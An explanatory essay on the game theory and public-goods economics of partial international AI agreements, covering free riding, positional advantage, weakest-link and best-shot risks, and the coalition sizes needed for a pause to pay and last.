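# How much a partial AI agreement achieves when states or companies outside it can gain an advantage

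## The question and the terms it needs

A partial AI agreement is a pact in which some of the states or companies that build advanced AI promise to limit dangerous development while others that could do the same damage stay out. The promise might be a cap on the computing power used in training, tests before release, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the most capable systems so that safety work can keep up. Economists have studied incomplete agreements for decades, mostly over climate and shared natural resources, and strategists have studied them in arms control. AI resembles both problems in some ways, and what a partial agreement achieves depends a good deal on which it resembles more.

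Four of the world's five leading AI powers might agree not to train anything more capable than what they already have until researchers can show that they know how to control the next generation, while the fifth refuses and carries on. The four would then have to decide whether to keep the pact, loosen it or drop it. People in the industry have a similar worry. In July 2026 Axios reported, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow down, and that the signers thought no lab could do it alone.

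The four are the *members*, and together they are the *coalition*. The fifth is a *holdout*, meaning a state or company that could affect the risk and stays outside. A country with no data centers or AI industry isn't a holdout if it doesn't sign, and its absence does the members little harm.

### Free riding and positional advantage

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Protection from an AI catastrophe is close to a public good. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI that escapes control as a public cost, since it threatens both the developer and its rival. When several parties work on safety separately, the overall level of safety can depend on the sum of their efforts, the smallest effort, or the largest. The sum is the easiest to quantify.

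Suppose that a power that holds back gives up 3 and adds 1 to the safety of each of the five powers, itself included. No power would do this alone, because it would give up 3 to gain 1. If all five hold back, each gains 5 and gives up 3, so it comes out 2 ahead. If only four do, each member gains 4 and gives up 3, so it is still 1 better off than with no pact, while the holdout gains 4 and gives up nothing. This is *free riding*, which means enjoying the safety that others provide without contributing to it. Economists have long known the pattern from climate and ozone. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) notes that once countries cooperate, each can gain even more by free riding on the others.

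Suppose now that the holdout uses the members' restraint to take customers, talent or military strength from them, and that this lowers each member's payoff by 2. Each member ends up with 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, compared with 0 if there were no agreement. The four have made the world safer but would have been better off without the agreement. The holdout's gain in power or market share because others hold back is its *positional advantage*. This is the usual concern in an arms race but a minor one in most climate economics, because a country that keeps burning coal seldom gains the means to dominate the countries that stop.

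Opinions differ enormously on how large that loss of 2 is in the case of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his 2024 essay in order to rebut it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead of a few months would let the leader dominate its rivals. A rival one step behind may still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or train its own on the leader's outputs, and a desperate rival may resort to sabotage. If small leads matter little, the members of a partial agreement lose less by holding back, but they also can't count on their own lead to keep a holdout in check.

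Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model both problems together in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's, and a disaster ends the profits of both. The positional part is β, which sets how strongly a rival's capability reduces a firm's profit. If β were zero, a rival's progress would hurt a firm only through the shared risk of disaster.

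When members cut back, chips, researchers and customers may move to the holdout, which then does more of what the members gave up. Economists call this *leakage*, and it reduces the safety the pact achieves even if the holdout gains no power over the members.

### Participation and compliance

*Participation* is about who joins an agreement, and *compliance* is about whether its members keep the rules. The holdout in the five-power case never joined, so it has not broken the agreement. A member that secretly trains a forbidden system fails on compliance. Usage varies, and Finus (2004), a survey of the economics of environmental treaties, counts both staying out and cheating as free riding.

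Barrett thought that people who conflate joining a treaty with complying with it misread the record. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), he granted that states mostly keep the treaties they sign, but a state has to keep only those it has joined, and it can usually withdraw after giving notice. If nothing deters a state from leaving, the question of whether it cheats hardly arises. He also argued that deterring states from leaving is the harder problem, and that solving it also solves cheating. The worst cheating a member would plausibly attempt is to do exactly what it would do as an outsider, so a punishment stiff enough to stop it from leaving is also enough to stop it from cheating. Smaller offenses need only smaller punishments. For AI, the argument also requires that other members can detect cheating, because a state's absence from an agreement is public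 but a training run can be secret.

Full participation doesn't end free riding either. Every country may sign a treaty because it requires almost nothing, and then, in Barrett's account, they all free ride together. Punishing countries that stay out is also difficult, since it usually hurts the punisher too. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, concluded in its Third Assessment Report that threats against free riders are not credible in most cases, and that the theory predicts incomplete participation.

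### Three games about racing

Whether the members can win over the holdout depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes, and game theorists have names for the common rankings. In the tables below, two powers, A and B, each choose to race or to hold back. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the order of the numbers matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, so a 4 is better than a 3 but the size of the gap has no meaning. A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

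**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

These numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to set out the view they oppose. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a version of this game for the United States and China in which the bad equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

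**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here the top two payoffs have changed places, so winning a dangerous race is worth less than having no race. Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so both holding back and both racing are Nash equilibria. Authors also call this game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes this game without naming it, writing that restraint makes sense only for a side that is confident the other is constrained too.

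**Chicken**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest payoffs swapped, so each side does worse if both race than if it alone holds back. The equilibria are the two outcomes where one side races and the other holds back. The textbook *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of a busy parent who would like someone else to bring the food for a school party, but would bring all of it rather than have no party.

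If a holdout will race whatever happens, the members do best to race too in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, where racing gives them a payoff of 2 and holding back gives them 0. In chicken these payoffs are reversed, so the members do best to keep holding back, and the holdout gains by appearing certain to race. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game call for different responses only if the holdout can still change its mind. In an assurance game, good evidence that the others are holding back is enough to bring it in. The same evidence makes racing more attractive in a prisoner's dilemma, so the members have to offer a reward or threaten a penalty.

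*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a rule for telling whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Let A be the prize for coming first and B the prize for coming second. Let *x*, below one half, be the chance that a careful country comes first against one that accelerates, and let *c* be the loss to both if either accelerates. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) but also brings the loss *c*. With prizes of 10 and 2 and an *x* of 0.25, the expected prize rises by 2. If *c* is 1, the country is better off accelerating and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but if *c* is 3, it is better off staying careful and the game is an assurance game.

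*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, bases the boundary on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds, nobody gains or loses. A lone racer gains W if all goes well and loses D in a catastrophe, so racing alone beats mutual restraint only while the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). That boundary is 50% if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter objected that a leader who expects AI to cure aging may value winning very highly. That would raise the boundary, to two thirds if winning is twice as good as catastrophe is bad.

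Both calculations assume that the two sides agree on the danger, but a holdout may well estimate it differently. If the boundary is 10%, members who put the risk at 20% are in an assurance game, while a holdout who puts it at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections won't bring that holdout in, but changing its estimate of the risk might.

If the danger is small enough, there is no dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, while two who both play safe earn 1 each. Game theorists call this deadlock. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the whole race. Safe pairs can expect 59 in total, and unsafe pairs can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so safe pairs do better once the total risk exceeds about 13%.

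The tables also have only two players, not five. Barrett called the gap between two-player and three-player dilemmas "huge". Two patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating. With three or more players who can renegotiate, as real governments can, it may be impossible to write a treaty that sustains full cooperation. The tables are best read as one power's choice against what it expects the others to do.

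### What an agreement buys

The value of a partial agreement is how much it reduces risk compared with no agreement, minus what its members give up. States or companies outside the agreement would have raced anyway, so only the extra risk they create because members held back counts against it. What members give up includes competitive position and earlier access to AI's benefits.

One can measure the fall in risk as a probability. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a racer who wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a pauser who wins never does. With two equally capable states and the model's low setting for technological uncertainty, each has a 50% chance of winning if both race, and the risk is 15%. If one pauses alone, its chance of winning drops to about 18% and the risk to about 12%. A one-sided pause thus lowers the risk by less than 3 percentage points and cuts the pauser's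 chance of winning by almost two thirds. In a winner-takes-all race, their formulas make pausing alone worthwhile only if a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival pauses as well, 1.6 times is enough. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a single accelerating country brings the full cost *c*, so a one-sided pause adds no safety. They list this assumption among those that could be relaxed.

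Time is the other unit, and probably the easier one to estimate. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest AI development, and that the danger depends on how far the best system is ahead of it. Suppose the members lead the holdout by eight months and pause, and that safety research moves at half the speed of racing. The best system in the world then doesn't improve for eight months, until the holdout catches up, and the gap between it and safety research shrinks by four months of racing progress. If everyone had raced, the gap would have grown by four months. The pause uses up the members' whole lead, so they can't repeat it if the holdout still won't stop.

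### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody can observe this sum directly for AI, so researchers work on different parts of it. Economists who study coalitions start from payoffs like those in the five-power case and derive how many members a pact needs before they benefit from it, and which of them would rather leave. Most of their results concern free riding. Researchers who model AI races add positional advantage and can show which assumptions lead competitors to hold back, but they choose their own numbers, so their results hold only if the risk or the prize is as large as they suppose. Laboratory experimenters can check whether people play such games as the equations predict, but volunteers playing for a few dollars may not behave as a defense ministry would.

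Climate economists run simulations on real trade and energy data to estimate the size of leakage and of the tariff that would bring a holdout in, though for carbon, not chips. Treaty histories are the best record of whether governments held back when they had a real rival outside the agreement, but there are few cases, and historians have to guess what would have happened without the treaty. Existing AI agreements and drafts show what members will commit to on paper, including how they plan to treat outsiders. Measurements of how far followers lag behind the best AI systems are the most direct evidence of how much time a pause can gain, since the lead was the upper limit in the eight-month example.

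## Three ways in which separate efforts combine, and the AI risks that fit each

In the five-power case, each power that held back added 1 to everyone's safety, so four members supplied four fifths of the safety that all five would have. For other dangers, four members may supply no safety if one careless power can undo their work, and the fifth power isn't needed if one power's work is enough for everybody. Economists call the rule that turns separate efforts into a total the *aggregation technology* of a public good.

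### The island and its dykes

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant can build a dyke against the sea. Rising water comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everyone has only as much protection as the person who built least. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, writes this as G = min{gᵢ}, where gᵢ is one person's contribution and G is the amount of the public good everyone gets. Hirshleifer named this rule the *weakest link* and compared it with *summation*, the usual assumption in economics, and the *best shot*, under which only the largest contribution counts.

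Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defenses to draw the same distinctions. A wall's strength may depend on the total work of its builders, or only on its lowest point, or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

Suppose that four members each put in an effort of 6 and a holdout puts in 1.

| Rule | Formula | Total | If the holdout raises its effort to 2 | If one member drops to 5 |
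|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| Weakest link | G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best shot | G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The rules also change each party's incentives. In Varian's model, each party weighs its own benefit from a working system against the cost of its effort. Under summation, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. Under the weakest link, nobody can free ride, because an islander who skimps on the dyke floods his own house too. The party with the lowest ratio sets the level, since building higher than the lowest dyke adds no protection.

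In a weakest-link problem, a group can get stuck at a low level of effort. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that any common level of effort, up to the level the least willing party would choose, is a Nash equilibrium. Everybody would be better off at the top of that range, but experiments haven't supported the idea that groups end up there.

Varian found that in a weakest-link problem it helps if one party moves first and the others can see what it does. The first mover knows that the others will match it up to their own limits, so the group reaches the highest effort in the range. In a summation problem, moving first in view of the others can do harm, because the first mover can commit to doing nothing and leave the work to somebody else. A power that pauses first may therefore lead others to pause too in a weakest-link problem, but in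 a summation problem it may only remove their need to pause.

Barrett sorted international problems by these rules in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases is summation, since it doesn't matter where the cuts take place. Discovering how to make a polio vaccine is best shot, because researchers in the United States did it and the whole world uses the result. Eradicating polio is weakest link, because every country has to take part. Barrett thought that a treaty could help with summation but may be the wrong tool for a weakest-link problem. Climate policy, by contrast, can succeed without Monaco and Montenegro, as Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*

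Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, proposes a remedy for each rule. He expects free riding under summation and recommends grants, loans and repeated dealings. For weakest-link goods, he recommends building up the countries that can't manage on their own. For best-shot goods, such as diverting a comet, he relies on a rich or dominant country to act, but warns that if several countries are capable, they would have to coordinate.

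### Cases in between

Few real problems fit a rule exactly. Cornes and Hartley use one formula for the whole range:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The βs are weights, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one party's effort can substitute for another's. When ρ is 1 and the weights are equal, the formula is ordinary summation. When ρ is below 1, smaller efforts count for more, which economists call a *weaker link*, and as ρ falls toward minus infinity the formula approaches the weakest link. When ρ is above 1, larger efforts count for more, which is called a *better shot*, and as ρ rises toward infinity the formula approaches the best shot.

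Suppose the five powers make efforts of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and each has a weight of one fifth, so that G is a kind of average. G is then 5 when ρ is 1, 3 when ρ is −1 and about 1.4 when ρ is −5. At a ρ of −1, one more unit of effort from the holdout raises G from 3 to 4.3, while one more unit from *each* of the four members raises it only to 3.2. In a weaker-link problem, members who have already done a lot may get more safety by helping the holdout than by doing more themselves, even if the holdout gives nothing in return.

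Free riding also becomes less attractive when ρ is negative, because a rise in the total makes each party's own effort more productive. Cornes and Hartley show that this effect can outweigh the incentive to free ride.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original paper, covers the cases between summation and the weakest link in another way. He ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives summation, and giving weight only to the smallest contribution gives the weakest link.

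Sandler's list includes two other rules that matter for AI. In a *weighted sum*, some countries' efforts count for more than others', as when a disease is spreading from one place. Under a *threshold*, efforts bring no benefit until their total passes some level. For example, if researchers need twelve months to learn how to control the next generation of AI, and lose their chance once the holdout catches up, the eight-month pause in the previous section may be worth very little.

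### The free driver

So far the worry has been that somebody does too little. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies the opposite case, in which one party does too much of something that others fear. Its example is geoengineering, meaning spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. Weitzman cites an estimated cost of about eight billion dollars a year, so a country with a medium-sized economy could afford to cool the whole planet to suit itself, whatever others thought of the side effects. He calls this a *free-driver* problem, in contrast to free riding, which leaves the world with too little of something good.

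If safety depends on the smallest amount of restraint that any power shows, then danger depends on the largest amount of risky activity that any power undertakes, so the same party can be both a weakest link and a free driver. But weak links and free drivers need different remedies. A weak link in Sandler's sense would like to do better but lacks the means, as when a company's poor security lets thieves copy a dangerous model, so money and training help. A free driver, such as a government that builds superintelligence because it expects to rule with it, wants the outcome it is producing.

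Weitzman proposes a voting rule under which countries can increase geoengineering only with a supermajority. In his model, a suitably chosen majority gives the best result for the world as a whole. No country has to pay another, because geoengineering costs so little that there is almost no expense to share. He calls the paper exploratory, and it makes strong assumptions, including that countries obey the vote, which a holdout hasn't agreed to do. Unlike geoengineering, the most capable AI systems are so expensive that only a few states and companies can afford to build them, so few could be free drivers today. That number will grow as any given capability becomes cheaper to reach.

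### Which rule fits which AI risk

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organizations, sorts AI safety work by the three rules. It puts basic safety capabilities and monitoring under the weakest link, breakthroughs in safety techniques under the best shot, and the joint development of safety standards under summation, which it calls aggregate effort. The paper sorts kinds of work, but an agreement aims to reduce particular risks, and a single risk can depend on several kinds of work.

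**Uncontrolled superintelligence** is the clearest candidate for a weakest-link risk. If an AI far more capable than people escaped its developer's control, it would not stay in the developer's country, and the care others had taken with their own systems would not protect them. Blomquist and colleagues similarly compare unsafe AI development to an outbreak of disease. But they would monitor every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI, which is broader than this risk requires. The risk depends only on the least careful of the parties able to build a superintelligence, and for now those are few.

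**Dangerous open weights** seem at first to follow the same rule, with the most permissive of the capable developers determining what criminals can get. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. If four powers withhold a model that could help someone make a pathogen and a fifth publishes an equally capable one, the four have only delayed access until that publication.

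Brooks's main objection to the island story, which applies here, is that an islander can build a second wall between his own land and his neighbor's. Brooks imagines a square island with one owner on each half, and takes the cost of a dyke along one side as the unit. Protecting only one's own coast costs 2 units, while enclosing one's half completely costs 3 and keeps it dry whatever the neighbor does. Separate defenses are still wasteful if both owners want protection, since they cost 5 units in total and a joint defense costs 4.

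Members of a partial agreement could build an inner wall against misuse of open weights from vaccines, screening of orders for dangerous DNA, and better computer security. Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, classed defense against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem and expected countries to respond by spending less on prevention and more on limiting the damage. Because members can protect themselves to some degree, open weights are a weaker-link problem. It is hard to say what an inner wall against a superintelligence would be.

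**Alignment methods and verification tools** are best-shot problems. Alignment methods make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and verification tools let one party check whether another is keeping its promises. If one team finds a method that works, every developer can use it, so the others lose little when a state or company outside the agreement doesn't help. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system behaves as specified.

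Barrett's chapter gives a test for whether anyone will pay for such a good. If the country that benefits most gains more than the whole cost, it will probably pay alone, as the United States did for polio vaccines. If no country gains that much but all of them together do, they have to pool their money, as European countries did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Alignment research may meet the first condition, since a developer has its own reasons to control what it builds. Tools for checking on rivals may not, because they are valuable mostly for the agreements they make possible.

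Work on understanding what happens inside a model helps people supervise it, but may also help them build a stronger and riskier one, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. Incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content are fairly easy to separate from capabilities, but methods for supervising very capable systems are not. When members share work of that kind, they may speed up the holdout's AI development as well as making its systems safer.

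**Race pressure and diffuse harms** are closest to summation. Race pressure is the push a developer feels from its rivals' progress, and each rival that slows down relieves some of it even if another carries on. A developer probably worries more about a rival three months behind than one three years behind, so this is a weighted sum. In the extreme case, a leader watches only its nearest rival, and restraint by everyone else does nothing to relieve the pressure. Diffuse harms, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and online fraud, come from many uses of many systems. A holdout adds its own share of harm without undoing what the members have prevented.

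Safety standards, which Blomquist and colleagues give as their example of summation, fit that category less well. Writing a standard is closer to a best shot, because one good standard is enough. Getting developers to follow it is a separate problem, and Blomquist and colleagues worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with looser rules. Flight cancels part of what an agreement's members achieve if the harm is diffuse, but a single permissive country could cancel all of it if the harm is a loss of control.

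### Independent attempts

The weakest-link label for superintelligence treats a holdout's attempt as if it were sure to end badly. Suppose instead that each developer who builds such a system has some chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the attempts are independent, like separate throws of dice. The world escapes only if every attempt goes well, so

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

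If five developers each have a *p* of 10%, the chance that all goes well is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the risk is 41%. If four of them stop, the risk falls to 10%. Four fifths of the developers have then removed about three quarters of the risk, much as they would under summation. The result is worse if the holdout is more reckless than the members, as the next table shows with the members' *p* held at 10%.

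| Holdout's own risk | Risk if all five build | Risk if only the holdout builds | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 10% | 31 |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 93% | 90% | 3 |

The formula behaves like summation when every *p* is small and like the weakest link when one *p* is close to 1. Five developers at 1% each produce a risk of 4.9%, almost the sum. So people who disagree about whether a partial agreement is worth having may disagree about how dangerous a single attempt is. Someone who thinks that any superintelligence built with present methods would escape control has good reason to call the problem a weakest link and to doubt that an agreement among four of five powers would achieve much. Someone who puts the chance of escape at 10% should expect such an agreement to achieve a great deal.

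In every row of the table, the members' restraint multiplies the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.5, from 59% to 90% in the top row and from 33% to 50% in the middle one. This ratio stays the same however reckless the holdout is, but a more reckless holdout lowers the starting chance, so the members' restraint adds fewer percentage points.

These figures hold only if the holdout behaves the same way whether or not the others stop. If leakage sped it up, its *p* might rise, and in the top row a rise from 10% to 41% would cancel the members' entire gain. But a holdout with no rivals close behind could take more care, and the members would then gain more than the table shows.

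The assumption that the developers' risks are independent is the weaker one. Developers use similar methods and read the same research, so a flaw in one system may be present in all. If each developer's 10% risk came entirely from a shared flaw, the total risk would be 10% with one developer or with five, and four members could stop without making anyone safer. If about half of it came from a shared flaw, with a 5% chance that the common method fails for everybody, five developers would produce a risk of about 27%, and it would still fall to 10% if the four members stopped.

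The effect of a one-sided pause also depends on whether only the winner of a race can cause a catastrophe or every racer can. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, described in the previous section, only the winner can, and a pause by one of two equal states lowered a 15% risk by less than 3 points. If both states could cause a catastrophe independently, the risk would start at about 28% and the same pause would lower it by almost 13 points. The winner-only assumption fits a system that gives its owner lasting control over everyone else's AI projects. If the winner can't stop the others from building, each further attempt adds its own risk.

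### When a risk changes class

A risk can move from one rule to another while an agreement is in force, most obviously because capability spreads. Suppose that five more developers become able to build the dangerous system, each with a *p* of 10%, and that none of them joins. The risk is 65% if all ten build and 47% if the same four members hold back. The members give up as much as before but reduce the risk by 18 percentage points instead of 31. Varian reaches a related result for parties whose costs differ. Adding more parties makes a system more reliable under summation, because the group is likelier to include someone with very low costs, but less reliable under the weakest link, because it is also likelier to include someone with very high costs. Since each new holdout reduces the effect of the members' restraint, an agreement among the few who can build a system now might do better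 to slow the spread of the means to build it.

Time can have the same effect. The 10% might be the risk from each year a developer continues its work. If all five developers carry on, the total risk passes one half in the second year. If only the holdout does, it passes one half in the seventh. The members' restraint gains about five years, but unless something else changes, the risk from the holdout alone keeps climbing toward certainty. Their restraint therefore adds up at first, as under summation, but the holdout eventually decides the outcome, as under the weakest link. If the members merely wait and then resume with the same methods, they bring back the risk they had removed. A pause lowers the final risk only if people use the time, for example to find safer methods or bring in the holdout.

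Safer methods would bring about the third change. Discovering one is a best shot, but its benefit depends on which developers choose to use it. Similarly, one laboratory can invent a vaccine, but the disease survives as long as it circulates anywhere. Suppose a new method cuts a developer's *p* from 10% to 1%. If all five developers use it, the risk falls from 41% to about 5%. If the holdout doesn't use it because it is too slow or too expensive, the risk is 13.5%, most of it from the holdout.

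That is still close to the 10% that the four members would reach by giving up the technology. Once a good method exists, members can agree to use it and keep building, with nearly all the safety that stopping would have given them. They also have a reason to give the method away, or even to pay the holdout to adopt it, since that would cut the risk from 13.5% to 5%, which is lower than they could reach by stopping.

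## How large an agreement must be to pay and to last

In the five-power pact, each of the four members ended up 1 better off than with no pact. With three members, each would have broken even, and with two, each would have lost 1. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) uses *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members are better off holding back than if nobody did, even if everybody else carries on. The members may resent the free riders, who do better still. If *k* equals the number of players, only an agreement that includes everyone is worth signing.

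How *k* changes as the number of players grows depends on what the members want. Schelling's shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough partners to share the cost. If three of them can pay for it and come out ahead, they still can when a hundred others use the light for free. Keeping a harbor clear is harder. Suppose a harbor clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once, and owners who join a scheme each sail a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 members put 30 vessels in the harbor at a time, so the other ten can sail whenever they like. With 120 owners, everyone has to join to keep the harbor clear. The number of owners who stay out matters for the harbor but not for the lighthouse. An AI agreement has something of both, because members gain safety from each other and may lose ground to each holdout.

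### Why a paying agreement may still shrink

An agreement can benefit its members and still fail to last if one of them would do better outside. In the early 1990s Carlo Carraro, Domenico Siniscalco and Barrett took a test for this from work on price cartels and applied it to environmental treaties. A coalition is stable if it is both *internally stable*, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable*, meaning no outsider would gain by joining. Caparrós and Finus (2016) point out in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* that the decisions to join or stay out then form a Nash equilibrium.

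Suppose ten states can each hold back or race. A state that holds back loses *c* and gives a benefit of *b* to each of the ten, including itself. If *k* states join an agreement to hold back, each member gets *bk* − *c* and each holdout gets *bk*, so members at least break even once *k* reaches *c*/*b*. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 2.5, that takes three members.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) divides this game into three stages. States first decide whether to join, then the members decide together whether to hold back, and finally each holdout decides for itself. Holdouts always race, because a state that held back alone would give up 2.5 to gain 1. Members hold back only if they gain as a group, so a state thinking of leaving must consider whether the rest would still hold back without it.

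| Members | Each member gets | Each holdout gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none left | 9 |

If one of four members leaves, the other three still profit and carry on, so the leaver gets 3 instead of 1.5. If one of three leaves, the other two would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. Only the agreement of three lasts. In general, the size of the stable coalition is *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number. When *c*/*b* is already a whole number, a group of that size only breaks even, and Barrett takes the next number up. This applies to the five-power case, where *c*/*b* is exactly 3. The pact of four lasts only if the three remaining states would give up after a departure, even though they would do no worse by carrying on.

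Each state that holds back gives up 2.5 and creates 10 of benefit, a net gain to the world of 7.5. Three members therefore produce a net gain of 22.5, or 30% of the 75 possible if all ten states joined, and the seven states outside the agreement get 21 of that 22.5.

Barrett notes that the decision to join has become a game of chicken. Every state wants to be one of the seven holdouts, but would join if the agreement would otherwise fail. If the states decide one after another, the first seven stay out and the last three join. A state that refuses early and convincingly does best, much as Varian's first mover does under summation.

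### When holdouts take something from members

Barrett's game contains free riding but no positional advantage. To add it, let each holdout take *a* from each member. A member now gets

*bk* − *c* − *a*(*n* − *k*)

where *n* is the number of states, and a holdout gets *bk* + *ak*. Members at least break even if

*k* ≥ (*c* + *an*)/(*a* + *b*)

With *a* at 1 and the other numbers as before, the right-hand side is 12.5/2, or 6.25, so the agreement needs seven of the ten states. This is still Barrett's game, with a cost of *c* + *an* and a benefit of *a* + *b*, so by the same stability result, the smallest agreement that leaves its members better off is the one that lasts.

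| Each holdout takes from each member (*a*) | Members needed | Share of the possible gain secured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 7 | 70% |
| 3 | 9 | 90% |
| 7 | 10 | 100% |

The required number of members approaches all ten as *a* grows. In the five-power case, where the holdout took 2 from each member, the formula gives 13/3, so all five powers must join, and each member of the four-power pact did lose 1.

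The last column of the table is more encouraging than one might expect. What holdouts take from members cancels out in the world total, so an agreement of seven secures 70% of the possible gain. A strong positional advantage rules out small agreements, but one that does form has to be large and so does more good. (The total counts a shift of power from members to a holdout as neutral, which few members would accept if they thought the holdout dangerous.)

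Such an agreement can't grow one state at a time, though. Six members would each lose 0.5, so no state wants to be among the first six unless it knows a seventh will join. If one of the seven later leaves, the other six do better to stop too, and all the safety is lost at once.

The threat of collapse keeps members in only if the others notice a departure quickly. A state that secretly leaves the agreement of seven gets 12 per round while the other six hold back, compared with 1.5 as an honest member. The extra 10.5 from one undetected round equals seven rounds of membership. In the agreement of three with no positional advantage, one undetected round is worth only three rounds of membership. If a short lead in AI leads to a lasting one, the agreement's later collapse would not cancel the gain.

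These figures assume that every holdout can exploit the members' restraint. Suppose instead that all ten states can do some harm with AI, but only one of those outside can build frontier systems and so take 1 from each member. Four members are then enough, because each gains 4 − 2.5 − 1 = 0.5. Two such holdouts raise the minimum to five members, and three raise it to six. But if a single holdout can take 7 from each member, the other nine states each lose 0.5 by holding back, even if all nine join.

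The holdouts' response matters at least as much. Suppose that *a* is 1 and each holdout, feeling less pressure from its rivals, slows down half as much as a member does, so it supplies half of the usual safety and takes half of the usual advantage. In an agreement of three, each member gains 3 from the members and 3.5 from the seven holdouts, gives up 2.5 by slowing down, and loses 3.5 to the holdouts' advantage, for a net gain of 0.5. The number of members needed falls from seven to three. With leakage, where each holdout speeds up by half as much as a member slows down, the number rises to eight. This example assumes how the holdouts respond, whereas researchers who model AI races try to work out which way a rival would respond.

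Schelling also considered what happens when players already act in blocs, as allies might. Suppose that the ten states form two blocs of five. If *a* is below 0.5, each bloc gains by holding back whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. If *a* is 1, a bloc that holds back alone loses 2.5 per state, while a bloc that races against a restrained rival gets 10 per state instead of the 7.5 from mutual restraint. The two blocs then face a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling showed that, with other payoffs, two blocs could also face an assurance game or a game of chicken.

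### Why large agreements tend to achieve little

In 1994 Barrett concluded that environmental treaties with many members tend to gain little, and that few countries will join or stay in a treaty where cooperation would gain a lot. The ten-state example shows why if we hold *b* at 1, so that nobody has a positional advantage, and change only the cost of holding back.

| Cost of holding back | Stable members | Possible gain | Gain secured |
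|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 55 | 27.5 |
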